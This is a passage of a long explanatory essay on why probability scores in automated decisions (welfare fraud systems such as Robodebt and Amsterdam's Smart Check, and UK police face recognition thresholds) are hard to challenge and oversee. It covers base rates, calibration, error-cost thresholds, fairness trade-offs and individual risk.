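# Why Probability Scores in Automated Decisions Are Hard to Challenge and to Oversee

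## What does a probability in an automated decision say?

Governments, banks, employers and police forces use software to make decisions about people, or to prepare decisions that an official then makes. Some of this software applies a fixed rule. For example, it adds up a person's income, compares the total with a limit, and pays or refuses a benefit. Other software compares the person with earlier cases whose outcomes are on record and produces a probability score, which estimates how likely it is that the person will default on a loan, for example, or has claimed a benefit wrongly. Somebody then acts on that score.

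When a rule produces a bad result, either the rule was poor or a fact it relied on was false, and one can usually show this from the single case. A probability estimate, even a good one, allows for either outcome. If a lender rejects applicants with an estimated 30 per cent chance of default, and the estimates are good, about seven in ten of them would have repaid. An applicant who would have repaid can complain that the policy is harsh, but she cannot easily show that the estimate was mistaken, because it already gave her a 70 per cent chance of repaying.

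### Robodebt: a wrong number that records could refute

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a useful contrast because it did a great deal of harm without any probability score. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on the conduct of six people involved, describes the calculation. The welfare department took a person's yearly income from the tax office, averaged it over the year's fortnights, and compared the average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department inferred that the person had under-reported their earnings and asked them to prove otherwise. If they did not, it demanded the money back.

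Deanna Amato was one of these people. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019) in her case, she earned $24,811 from a café in the tax year 2011–12 and drew a student allowance for the last few months of it. The department divided her income by 366 days and multiplied by 14, which gave $949.05 a fortnight. It replaced the amounts she had reported with that figure and calculated a debt of $2,924.28. It sent its letters to an address she had left, and took her tax refund before she knew of any debt. When she telephoned, an officer corrected a wrong start date but kept the averaging, which reduced the debt only to $2,504.42. After she went to court, the department asked her former employer and bank for their records and found that it had overpaid her by $1.48.

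Victoria Legal Aid, which represented her, explains that entitlement depends on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. Payslips show those earnings, so the records could settle the matter. The averaging assumed a steady wage, which many people on benefits do not have, as the same court's summary in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) notes. Between 2015 and 2019 the government used this averaging to unlawfully claim at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. People could refute a debt, but it was hard because they had to find the evidence and some of the debts went back to 2010–11.

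Suppose the department had instead written to Amato that people with her work history had a 70 per cent chance of having been overpaid by a substantial sum. Her payslips would still prove that she had not been, but they would not disprove the 70 per cent figure, which already implies that about three in ten people with her work history were not.

### From recorded facts to a home visit

Amsterdam built a system of this second kind, Smart Check, to select welfare applications for investigation. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained its code and documentation. *Researchworthiness* (a machine-translated title), an official entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, describes how staff were meant to use it. With both sources, we can follow a single applicant through the whole process.

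She applies for welfare. The city already holds data on her address, housing, income, assets and any past benefits. The system draws 15 features from such data, which are recorded facts in a form that a model can use. The model, which the city trained on past investigations, combines the features into a risk score. A score above 0.56, the threshold set by the city, flags the application as "investigation-worthy". An employee in the enforcement department then checks whether the application deserves a closer look. If it does, a colleague investigates and may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit her at home. A third employee, in the income department, decides whether she gets the money.

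Every such chain has four parties. The provider builds or supplies the system, and the deployer uses it. The operator, here the enforcement employee, sees the output and acts on it or overrides it. The applicant is the person affected. Amsterdam was both provider and deployer, but these are often separate organisations. British police forces, for example, mostly buy face recognition software from companies such as NEC, Cognitec and Idemia, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. In Denmark, the company NNIT develops fraud control algorithms to the specifications of ATP, a body that works on the country's benefits. NNIT cited confidentiality when researchers asked about the contracts, according to their account on GIJN, a site for investigative journalists.

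Smart Check estimated the probability that an application was worth investigating, not that it was fraudulent. The model learned from cases that caseworkers had labelled as worth investigating, and the city admitted that this labelling was open to subjective interpretation. No document can prove that an application was worth investigating the way a payslip can prove what someone earned.

### Ten thousand claims

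In an invented example, an agency receives 10,000 benefit claims, of which 100 are fraudulent. Its system flags 90 of the fraudulent claims and 495 (5 per cent) of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases in which the thing looked for is present, here 1 per cent. A false positive is a case that the system flags wrongly, and the false positive rate is the share of truly negative cases that it flags, here 495 out of 9,900, or 5 per cent. Only 90 of the 585 flags are right, about 15 per cent, so an official who opens a flagged file will most likely be looking at an honest claim.

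The reason is that honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them affects a large number of people. If 1,000 of the 10,000 claims were fraudulent and the system performed as before, it would flag 900 fraudulent claims and 450 honest ones, and two-thirds of its flags would be correct. Overall accuracy is a poor guide for the same reason. A system that never flagged anybody would catch no fraud but would sort 99 per cent of claims correctly, compared with about 95 per cent for the system in the original example.

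The false positive rate and the share of flags that are wrong are different quantities, and a group can have the higher false positive rate but the lower share of wrong flags. Lighthouse Reports calculated both for Amsterdam's first model. Among applicants who did not merit investigation, the model flagged 25.86 per cent of the Dutch and 43.88 per cent of the non-Dutch. Yet 39.60 per cent of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, against 33.33 per cent of those on non-Dutch applicants. The published figures imply that this is because about 60 per cent of non-Dutch applicants in that set of cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", compared with only about 47 per cent of Dutch applicants. Lighthouse Reports warns that the caseworkers who assigned these labels may have mislabelled non-Dutch applicants more often.

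Most of a system's flags can be right even when the base rate is low. POST reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 live face recognition alerts in 2024–25 were true, with a false positive rate of 0.0003 per cent. Ten false alerts at that rate imply roughly three million scanned faces, so true matches were far rarer than fraud is in the invented example. The alerts were nearly all right because the false positive rate was thousands of times lower than 5 per cent.

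### Calibration

So far the system has only flagged or not flagged. If it also gives each claim a score, one can ask whether the scores agree with what happens. Calibration is that agreement: of the cases scored 0.7, about 70 per cent turn out positive. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, states the condition for any set of cases. The scores must add up to the number of events that occur,

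Σ pᵢ = Σ yᵢ,

where pᵢ is the score of case i, and yᵢ is 1 if the event occurs in that case and 0 if it does not.

Calibration is a weaker property than it may sound. A system that gave each of the 10,000 claims a score of 0.01 would be calibrated, since the scores add up to 100, the number of fraudulent claims, but it would not help find the fraud. A system that gave about 0.15 to the 585 flagged claims and 0.001 to the rest would also be calibrated, and far more useful. It would still give the same score to the 90 fraudulent and 495 honest claims among those flagged. According to Höltgen, we can learn from calibrated scores how many events will occur, but not which ones. He also argues that every probability depends on which facts about a situation somebody chose to take into account, which matters when a person tries to dispute her score.

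Calibration on one set of cases does not guarantee it on another. More than half of the cases in Amsterdam's training data were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas the city's old manual process had flagged only around 7 per cent of real cases. If half of all cases are positive, a calibrated score of 0.56 means odds of 56 to 44. If only 7 per cent are positive and nothing else differs, the same evidence supports odds about thirteen times lower, or a probability of roughly 9 per cent. This calculation simplifies Amsterdam's case, because the 7 per cent is the share caseworkers flagged, which may differ from the true share, and the city had also reweighted its training data to reduce bias. Still, the 2023 pilot had the result one would expect. Investigations increased, but the chance that an investigation would find something barely changed from the manual process. Lighthouse Reports thinks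 the threshold was too low, though it finds the worse performance hard to attribute to one cause. The city shelved the system in November 2023.

### What people call confidence

A confidence score is a number that a system attaches to its output to indicate how certain that output is. The term covers quite different kinds of numbers, and only some of them behave like probabilities.

A calibrated probability is backed by a comparison of scores with outcomes, but many uses do not need calibration. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation study of the US food-benefit programme, a model predicts each case's probability of a payment error, and reviewers check cases from the highest probability down. Halving every prediction would not change the order, so calibration hardly matters for this purpose. It would matter if someone told a caseworker that a household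 had a 40 per cent chance of an error. According to the study, cases near the top of the list may contain no error.

A raw classifier output is what a model produces before anyone has made that comparison. A classifier sorts cases into classes, such as fraud and not fraud, and many classifiers return a number between 0 and 1 for each case. Cen, Siderius and colleagues point out in *Making Sense of AI Risk Scores* that people often treat neural network outputs as probabilities merely because they fall in that range, with little evidence that they are probabilities. Raw scores can still be used sensibly without treating them as probabilities. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026), a study of systems that approve or block payments, takes its candidate thresholds from quantiles of the scores, so each threshold marks a place in the ranking, such as the riskiest 5%. It uses audits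 of past decisions to determine the actual error rates.

Face recognition software turns the face in each of two images into a numerical template, then calculates a similarity score that measures how alike they are. Some police systems disregard scores below 0.6. A score of 0.6 does not mean there is a 60 per cent chance that the passer-by is the wanted person. That chance also depends on how likely the wanted person was to walk past the camera and how many other people who resemble him walked past it, which can't be determined from the two templates.

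Sometimes the operator sees only a risk band, such as "low" or "high", instead of a number. For two decades, more than a hundred Dutch municipalities used the *fraudescorekaart*, a spreadsheet and a script that sorted benefit recipients by fraud risk. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* describes how people in the "high risk" group often faced extra checks, including unannounced home visits. An operator who sees only the bands can't tell how much two people's scores differ, and people in different bands may have closer scores than people in the same band.

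Language models, the systems behind chatbots, add another kind of probability statement. When asked how sure it is of an answer, a model may write "almost certainly" or "90 per cent". The model generates this statement as text, just as it generates the answer. To test whether "90 per cent" is really a probability, one would have to collect many answers given with that figure and check whether about nine in ten were correct. For "almost certainly", one would first have to decide what share of correct answers the phrase stands for.

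Even a well-calibrated probability can leave its reader unsure what it reflects. Cen and colleagues imagine a job applicant whose predicted chance of success at a company is 20 per cent. The figure might be low because of her abilities, or equally because she studied chemistry and the only other chemist the company had hired did badly. In the second case, she would surely want to respond.

The invented agency with its 585 flags faces all of these difficulties. It is unclear whether the provider, the deployer or nobody in particular decided to accept a system that would flag 495 honest people. An honest claimant who wants to dispute her score may find that it was accurate for the group of claims that included hers. The official who opens her file needs to know that a flagged claim has about a 15% chance of being dishonest, not 90%. If she goes without money for two months while someone checks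 her bank statements, the agency can reply that the system made no more mistakes than expected, but that doesn't settle who is accountable to her for this mistake.

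## Who decides how many errors are acceptable?

The invented agency flagged 495 honest claims and caught 90 fraudulent ones. With a higher threshold, it would investigate fewer honest people but miss more fraud, and a lower one would do the opposite. The agency can use past claims to estimate how many errors of each kind to expect at each threshold. Those estimates aren't enough to choose a threshold, because the choice also depends on how bad it is to investigate an honest person and how bad it is to miss a fraud.

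### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a case has a probability p of being positive, and an official can either act on it or leave it alone. If she acts, she makes a mistake only if the case is negative, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × (cost of a false positive). If she leaves it alone, she makes a mistake only if the case is positive, and the expected cost is p × (cost of a miss). She should therefore act when

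p × (cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false positive),

and solving for p gives the threshold:

p > cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a miss).

If a false positive does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 4, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. The official should then act on some cases that are probably negative, because a miss would be worse. If a false positive does 4 units of harm and a miss does 1, the threshold is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms.

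Each of the agency's 585 flagged claims had about a 15 per cent chance of being fraudulent. If a false positive counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed fraud as 4, the threshold for investigating is 0.2, so the agency should investigate none of them. Investigating every flagged claim would cause 535 units of harm, 495 from investigating honest claimants and 40 from the ten frauds the system missed, compared with 400 for investigating nobody. If a missed fraud is instead nine times as bad as a false positive, the threshold drops to 0.1. Investigating the flagged claims then causes 585 units of harm and investigating nobody causes 900, so the system becomes worth using even though its accuracy has not changed.

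The derivation assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, that correct decisions cause no loss, and that all false positives are equally bad. The last assumption is often wrong, since a request for bank statements may annoy one claimant and leave another without rent money. The formula also adds together losses that fall on different people. A false positive harms an honest claimant while a miss wastes public money, and no market sets a rate for exchanging one for the other.

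The formula also works in reverse. Anyone who acts on calibrated scores above a threshold t is treating a false positive as t/(1 − t) times as bad as a miss. Taken at face value, Amsterdam's threshold of 0.56 meant that the city treated a needless investigation as about 1.3 times as bad as a missed case. But a score of 0.56 may have meant a probability of only about 9 per cent among real applicants. In that case, the city was acting as though a missed case was about ten times as bad as a needless investigation, which nobody could have known from the threshold alone.

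### Inductive risk

The philosopher Richard Rudner (1953) made a similar argument about science in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. He argued that because evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, we want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake inductive risk. On Rudner's argument, accepting a given risk of error is an ethical judgement, even when the person making it considers it technical.

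Richard Jeffrey (1956) replied, in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, that scientists need not accept hypotheses at all. They can report probabilities and leave the decision to others. A provider can similarly say that it only supplies the score and the deployer sets the threshold. This is a reasonable division of labour, but the provider's work still involves value judgements. Heather Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, pointed out that scientists also risk error much earlier, when they classify their evidence. Her main example was a study of rats exposed to dioxin, in which pathologists had to decide whether borderline liver slides showed cancer. Different experts counted different numbers of tumours on the same slides. A pathologist who counts every doubtful slide as a tumour makes dioxin look more dangerous than one who counts none of them.

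Amsterdam's caseworkers faced the same choice as the pathologists when they labelled past cases as worth investigating or not. If they labelled doubtful cases as worth investigating, the model learned to give similar applicants higher scores, whatever threshold the city chose afterwards. Rudner's argument implies that somebody chooses which error rate is acceptable, and that expertise in statistics does not by itself qualify them to do so. It doesn't imply that all error rates are equally good or that engineers should choose among them.

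### The Police National Database

British police made such a choice in 2024 and then reversed it. They can compare a picture of an unknown suspect, for example from a security camera, with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. Cognitec's software returns the photographs with the highest similarity scores as candidates, leaving out any that score below a threshold. Because these scores are not probabilities, the police cannot simply put the harm of each kind of error into the formula, but they face the same trade-off between false positives and misses.

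The National Physical Laboratory tested the software for the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, and described the test in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The test used pictures of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, and a reference set of about 180,000 custody photographs. In 3,513 searches, the volunteer's own photograph was in the set and the software should have found it. In another 3,914, it was absent, so any candidate above the threshold was a false positive.

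| Threshold | Searches that found the true match | False positive rate, everyone | False positive rate, Black women | False positive rate, white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

The best-known results are the false positive rates at a threshold of 0.80, which were 5.5 per cent for Black people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 0.04 per cent for white people. The laboratory picked this threshold because the differences were visible there, and did not state that the police use it. News reports often give the rates without the threshold, as Eastern Eye's *UK police wrongly arrest Asian man in Southampton after facial recognition error* does. At the same threshold, the rate was also higher for women (3.8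 per cent) than for men (1.5 per cent), and much lower for people over 41 (0.1 per cent) than for younger groups. The rate for white people has a standard error as large as the rate itself, so the common claim that the software is a hundred times worse for some groups is imprecise, although the gap is far too large to be chance.

These rates describe the people the police are searching for, but a false positive harms the person in the database whose photograph comes up. According to the laboratory, that person usually belongs to the same demographic group as the person being sought.

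Raising the threshold reduces false positives for every group, but it can widen the relative gap between groups. Black women had about five times the false positive rate of white women at 0.70, and about a hundred times at 0.80. Someone who wants fewer wrong candidates will prefer 0.80, while someone who looks only at the ratio between groups will prefer 0.70, even though nearly three-quarters of the searches for Black women produced a false positive at that threshold. At 0.90 there were no false positives, but the software found the true match for 97.9 per cent of Asian people, 91.3 per cent of white people and 86.9 per cent of Black people.

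The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, responded to the early findings by raising the threshold. Drawing on the council's internal documents, Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the share of searches returning a potential match then fell from 56 to 14 per cent, and that the council reversed its decision after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. In the documents, the council acknowledged that the higher threshold had significantly reduced the bias, but described "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

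Accounts of the dates differ a little. In *Police*, a written answer to Parliament, policing minister Jones (2026) put the first draft findings in March 2024 and the final report in April 2025, so the council must have acted on a draft. Wilding and Boffey report that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, and that the council then raised the threshold and reversed itself the following month. According to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, a summary of the police inspectorate's later review, the council told chief constables about the higher threshold in November 2024 and lowered it again later that month. Both accounts could be right if the council took its decision in October and announced it in November, but the laboratory's report gives no dates for the change. Either way, the higher threshold seems to have lasted only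 weeks.

The fall from 56 to 14 per cent doesn't show whether the police lost real leads, because it counts right and wrong candidates together. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 removed every false positive and about 8 per cent of the true matches. If police searches behaved in the same way, most of the lost candidates were the wrong people. The police probably lost more true matches than the test suggests, because the laboratory's pictures were generally good and a blurred image of the right man may well score below a high threshold. But the police database is also about a hundred times larger than the laboratory's reference set, so it contains many more strangers who might resemble a suspect. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner counted only 57 matches or leads from 3,813 searches that Police Scotland made of the same database. That figure may leave out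 candidates whom officers had already rejected, so one can't compare it directly with the 56 per cent, but it is a reason to doubt that most candidates were real leads.

Amanda Blakeman, the chief constable who leads on the database for the council, defended the reversal in a statement carried by DESIblitz, a news site. She said the council had acted "to best protect the public from those who could cause harm" and was confident that existing safeguards protected people from the bias. In terms of the formula, she was arguing that a miss does far more harm than a false positive. A trained user and an investigator must both look at every potential match and find other evidence before acting on it. If they always did this, a false positive would take up little more than their time, and a low threshold would make sense.

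Alvi Choudhury's case suggests that a false match can do much more harm. In January 2026 police arrested him at home in Southampton for a burglary 100 miles away, after the software had matched him to camera footage. They held him for nearly ten hours. According to Eastern Eye, the force defended the arrest by saying that officers had compared the images themselves. We can't tell from one case how often this happens, or whether a higher threshold would have prevented it. The council's documents record no reports of wrongful arrests from these searches up to November 2025, and the inspectorate could not establish whether the bias had led to any. Biometric Update notes that forces also could not clearly show that the searches had improved their performance. The council therefore weighed two kinds of harm against each other without good measurements of either.

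The current setting is not public. The Home Office and the council refused to disclose it to Wilding and Boffey. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's work reports that the police's setting finds over 99 per cent of true matches. On the laboratory's figures, this would mean a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, and so a false positive rate for Black women of roughly 10 per cent or more. This is an inference, and neither body has confirmed it.

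### When groups cannot be equal in every respect

The gaps in the laboratory's test are not inevitable. Differences in base rates can't explain them, because the reference photographs were balanced by sex and ethnic group and the test measured false positives only in searches with no true match to find. The software rated pictures of different Black women as more alike than pictures of different white women. Cognitec released the tested version in 2020 and has updated it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Better software might let the police reduce both kinds of error at once.

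Probability scores pose a further difficulty, which better software can reduce but can't remove unless it predicts perfectly. Suppose a system gives people in two groups a score of either 0.8 or 0.2 and flags those who score 0.8. The scores are calibrated in both groups, but the groups have different base rates.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Scored 0.8 and flagged | 500, of whom 400 positive | 200, of whom 160 positive |
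| Scored 0.2 and not flagged | 500, of whom 100 positive | 800, of whom 160 positive |
| Base rate | 50% | 32% |
| False positive rate | 100 of 500 = 20% | 40 of 680 = 5.9% |
| Share of positives missed | 100 of 500 = 20% | 160 of 320 = 50% |

A flag is right 80 per cent of the time in both groups, so an official can read it the same way for everyone. But a person who has done nothing wrong is more than three times as likely to be flagged if she belongs to group A. Amsterdam's first model had a similar pattern, with non-Dutch applicants in place of group A.

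The system could equalise the false positive rates by flagging only 147 of the 500 high scorers in group A, while still flagging everyone with the same score in group B. It could instead flag another 120 people in group B who scored only 0.2, 96 of them wrongly. Both remedies treat people with the same score differently because of their group, and the second also harms people in group B without helping anyone in group A.

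Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, used an identity to show that this is a general problem:

false positive rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m),

where b is the base rate, v is the share of flags that are right, and m is the share of positives missed. If v and m are the same in two groups but b differs, the false positive rates must differ too. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan (2016) proved a related result for the scores themselves in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for people who turn out positive, and the same average score for people who turn out negative. All three can hold together only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

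The conflict is small when base rates are close, and a recorded difference in base rates may come from biased labels. But where the difference is real, somebody has to decide which inequality to accept. Honest people in group A have reason to want equal false positive rates, while an official deciding which files to open has reason to want flags that mean the same for everyone.

### Does a written threshold expose the choice?

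Human discretion involves the same trade-offs, and Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2018) argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that algorithms can make them easier to see. An officer looking through an album of photographs also has to decide how close a resemblance counts as a match. He probably can't state his standard, and it may be stricter in the morning than at the end of a shift. Nobody can make him repeat the search at five different standards to count his mistakes at each one.

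The laboratory did this with the software, and it's hard to see how anyone could otherwise have found the difference between Black and white women so precisely. The police chiefs knew that a higher threshold would reduce the bias, and they recorded the loss of potential matches that came with it. The argument holds to that extent.

However, few people could see the trade-off apart from those making it. The ICO, the data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias until the week before, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The public learned about the raised threshold and its reversal from journalists about a year later. The laboratory has published the error rates for the current setting, but outsiders can't look them up without knowing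 what that setting is.

Police are more open about live face recognition, which scans passers-by. A government table, *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, lists a threshold of 0.64 for cameras at the port of Holyhead. According to PoliticsHome, Suffolk Police's policy is to use 0.55 or higher where possible, but they may go lower in exceptional cases, such as a search for suspects just after a terrorist attack. One can't compare these numbers with Cognitec's, because each algorithm has its own scale. Suffolk's exception fits the formula, since a miss does more harm when an attacker is at large. Residents can also read the policy and object to it.

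For the Police National Database, one chief constable sets the threshold for all forces on behalf of the council, as Jones told Parliament in March 2026. The Home Office provides the system but issues no guidance on thresholds. Jones also said that the new algorithm, from the company Idemia, "can be used at settings with no statistically significant bias". In *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a letter to the Home Secretary, the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked whether the police would have to use those settings. The question matters because the old software also had such a setting, at least for false positives. At a threshold of 0.85, the laboratory found no statistically significant difference between groups, and the software still identified 97.4 per cent of true matches.

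## Can a person show that a probability about them is wrong?

Suppose a lender refuses everyone whose estimated risk of default is above 0.5, and one applicant scores 0.7. She is sure she would repay and wants to show that the score is wrong. But a score of 0.7 is consistent with both repayment and default, so neither would refute it. A single outcome can refute only a score of exactly 0 or 1. And because the lender refuses her the loan, no one can observe whether she would have repaid it.

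Calibration is easier to test than one person's score because it concerns many people. Suppose 1,000 applicants each score 0.7. If the scores are correct and the defaults are independent, the number of defaults will rarely differ from 700 by more than about 30. A total of 450 defaults would therefore show that the scores were too high on average, but not whose scores were too high. One applicant may have deserved 0.2 and another 0.7, though it is unclear what it means for one person to deserve a particular number.

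### Probabilities for one person

Statisticians disagree about what a probability for one person means. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2018) sorts the competing accounts by whether they treat probability as a property of groups or of single cases. On a group account, a loan applicant's 0.7 probability of default means that 70 per cent of some specified set of people default. On one single-case account, it is a degree of belief, expressed as the odds at which someone with particular information would bet on the applicant defaulting. On another, it is a tendency in the applicant herself, much as arsenic has a tendency to kill. Dawid notes that there is little guidance on how to measure such a tendency except by counting outcomes in a group.

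People often treat a probability about a group as if it were a probability about one person. The actress Angelina Jolie wrote in 2013 that her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87 per cent. Dawid traces the figure to a genetics company's website, which gave risks of "up to 87%" for people with a mutation in either of two genes.

Dawid describes an attempt to express the gap between group and individual as a margin of error, made in a dispute over tools that predict violence. Hart and colleagues (2007) imagined a card player who loses if he draws a diamond and otherwise wins. Over 10,000 deals he can expect to win between 74 and 76 per cent of the time, but for a single deal they calculated an interval of 12 to 99 per cent. Dawid rejects this because a single deal is either won or lost, and no interval usefully describes that. Our applicant would therefore gain little by demanding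 such a margin of error, but she has a better complaint if the lender compared her with the wrong people.

### The reference class problem

Dawid distinguishes two ways of connecting a person's probability with observable frequencies. One goes from the group to the individual. To estimate the chance that Alice will die within a year, an insurer finds a group of people like her, called her reference class, and gives her the group's death rate. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) points out that Alice belongs to many such groups. She may be a 65-year-old woman with high blood pressure, but she also has a weight, a job and a vaccination history, and each combination of these facts defines a group with its own death rate. The insurer can't use everything it knows about her, because too few people would share all of it. The reference class problem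 is that the insurer has to choose which facts to use, and the data don't determine that choice.

Dawid's example is a student called Karl who is about to take a statistics exam. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Karl has failed 10 per cent of his other exams and that 40 per cent of the other students have failed statistics. Someone who looks at Karl's record will put his risk of failing at 10 per cent, and someone who looks at the exam will put it at 40 per cent. Both have used a real frequency correctly. A better estimate would combine Karl's ability with the difficulty of the exam, but Dawid says it is far from obvious how to do this.

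He does think it is reasonable to borrow a group's rate, provided the person making the estimate has no information that distinguishes the group's members in a relevant way. If you know nothing about the students, the overall failure rate is a fair estimate for each of them. Once you learn that Karl is unusually bright, it is no longer a fair estimate for him, even though the rate hasn't changed. An applicant can use this condition against a lender by pointing to a known fact that sets her apart from the people whose defaults produced her score.

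Most machine learning takes the other approach, which goes from the individual to the group. A model gives each person a probability directly, and its users then check the probabilities against outcomes in groups. If the average score of nurses is 0.3 and half of them default, the model is wrong about nurses. A model can pass this test for many groups, but Roth and colleagues note that two models can both pass it and still differ widely about many individuals. Dawid argues that the approach does lead to essentially unique individual risks, but these are relative to a stated body of information, and usually nobody can compute them. So a bank that sees our applicant's current account and a shop that sees only her postcode could give her very different scores without either being mistaken.

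### How two models can correct each other

Even if data can't determine the applicant's probability, they can settle many disagreements about it. Roth and colleagues prove that two people who accept the same data cannot keep disagreeing substantially about most individual probabilities if they are willing to correct their models.

Suppose one model gives each of 1,000 people a score of 0.7 and another gives each of them 0.4. The first predicts 700 positive outcomes and the second 400. Because the scores differ by 0.3, at least one model must be off by 0.15 or more, whatever the true rate is. If 450 people, or 45 per cent, have positive outcomes, the first model is too high by 0.25 on average and the second is too low by 0.05. The first model is therefore wrong about this group, and it can be improved by subtracting 0.25 from each person's score, which gives 0.45.

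The corrected model is more accurate by a standard measure, squared error, which is the average of (score − outcome)², with the outcome counted as 1 or 0. Roth and colleagues show that the correction reduces it by exactly

(the group's share of the population) × (the correction)².

Within the group of 1,000, the squared error falls from 0.31 to 0.2475, a reduction of 0.25² = 0.0625. If the group is a tenth of the population, the error over the whole population falls by 0.00625.

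The models now give 0.45 and 0.4. Their owners can stop here if they had agreed to ignore differences below 0.1. If they want closer agreement, they can raise the second model's scores by 0.05.

Real models do not give everyone in a group the same score, so the procedure first collects everyone whose two scores differ by more than the agreed margin. It separates the people the first model scores higher from those the second does, because the differences could otherwise cancel out. It then compares average scores with average outcomes in each set, corrects the worst discrepancy and starts again with the updated models. Each correction lowers a model's squared error by at least a fixed amount. Squared error cannot fall below zero, so the corrections must end, and they end only when the models nearly agree about nearly everyone.

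The amount of data needed depends on how few disagreements between the models one will tolerate, not on how complicated the models are. By Roth and colleagues' formula, halving the share of people about whom the models may still disagree requires roughly eight times as much data. Neither model can have learned from these data, and the data must represent the population in question. Representative data are hard to get in lending, because a lender doesn't find out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

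### What the result leaves open for one person

The procedure guarantees that forecasts will agree, but not that they will be correct. Roth and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary worlds. In one, every day has a 50 per cent chance of rain. In the other, God randomly chose, before time began, the half of all days on which it would certainly rain. Nobody could use past weather records to distinguish these worlds. Two forecasters who both say 50 per cent every day agree, but in the second world they are both wrong every day. Nothing would force them to admit that their model could be improved until a third forecaster predicted new days more accurately.

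The result also doesn't guarantee agreement about any given person. Roth and colleagues imagine that two reconciled models agree to within one percentage point for 99 per cent of people, and that someone called Kasey is in the other 1 per cent. The models' agreement about other people doesn't help Kasey, and Roth and colleagues concede that they can say nothing about his true probability. But they can promise that few people are in his position, which makes it feasible for an institution to treat such people generously. It could give their cases more time and human attention, or use whichever of the two predictions is better for the person.

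Being among the 99 per cent may not be enough either, because two models can agree to within one percentage point and still lead to opposite decisions. This happens, for example, if the threshold is 0.5 and the models give a person probabilities of 0.495 and 0.505.

Roth and colleagues also describe how people could challenge a model after it is in use. A challenger names a group, and the system compares the model's average score for the group with what happened to its members. If the group is large enough and the gap wide enough, the system accepts the challenge and corrects the scores. It rejects challenges on behalf of groups that are too small, including a single person. Our applicant could, for example, show that the model overestimates the risk of nurses on temporary contracts, but she would need the repayment records of many such nurses. If the challenge succeeded, her score would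 fall along with theirs, whether or not she was likely to repay.

### When equally accurate models disagree

Suppose two models each misjudge 100 people out of the same 1,000, so both are 90 per cent accurate. They could misjudge the same 100 and agree about everybody, or misjudge entirely different people and disagree about 200. Researchers call it predictive multiplicity when equally accurate models give the same person conflicting predictions.

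*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) treats conflicting predictions from comparable models as a normal result of building models, not a sign of bad work. Developers have to choose which data to use, how to clean them and what type of model to train, and different reasonable choices lead to models that make mistakes about different people. A job applicant may therefore be rejected because of a choice that the developers could just as reasonably have made differently. The paper recommends that providers train several comparable models and tell deployers which people receive conflicting predictions.

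This seems to contradict the reconciliation result, which implies that two equally accurate models that differ substantially can always be improved. Roth and colleagues explain that multiplicity arises when developers stay within one type of model, such as a short decision tree or a points system. The reconciliation corrections may produce a different type of model. In the example above, the corrected model is the old one plus an instruction to subtract 0.25 whenever the other model's score is much lower, so using it requires running both models. An agency that adopted it would have to give up having a points system that its staff could work out by hand.

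Singh and Castillo (2026) found less multiplicity than earlier work would suggest. Their paper, *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, examined RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether an inmate will reoffend. It combines 43 features, such as the age at which an inmate's criminal activity began and their level of education, and sorts inmates into low, medium and high risk. Staff take account of the result in their assessments, and judges do so in parole decisions.

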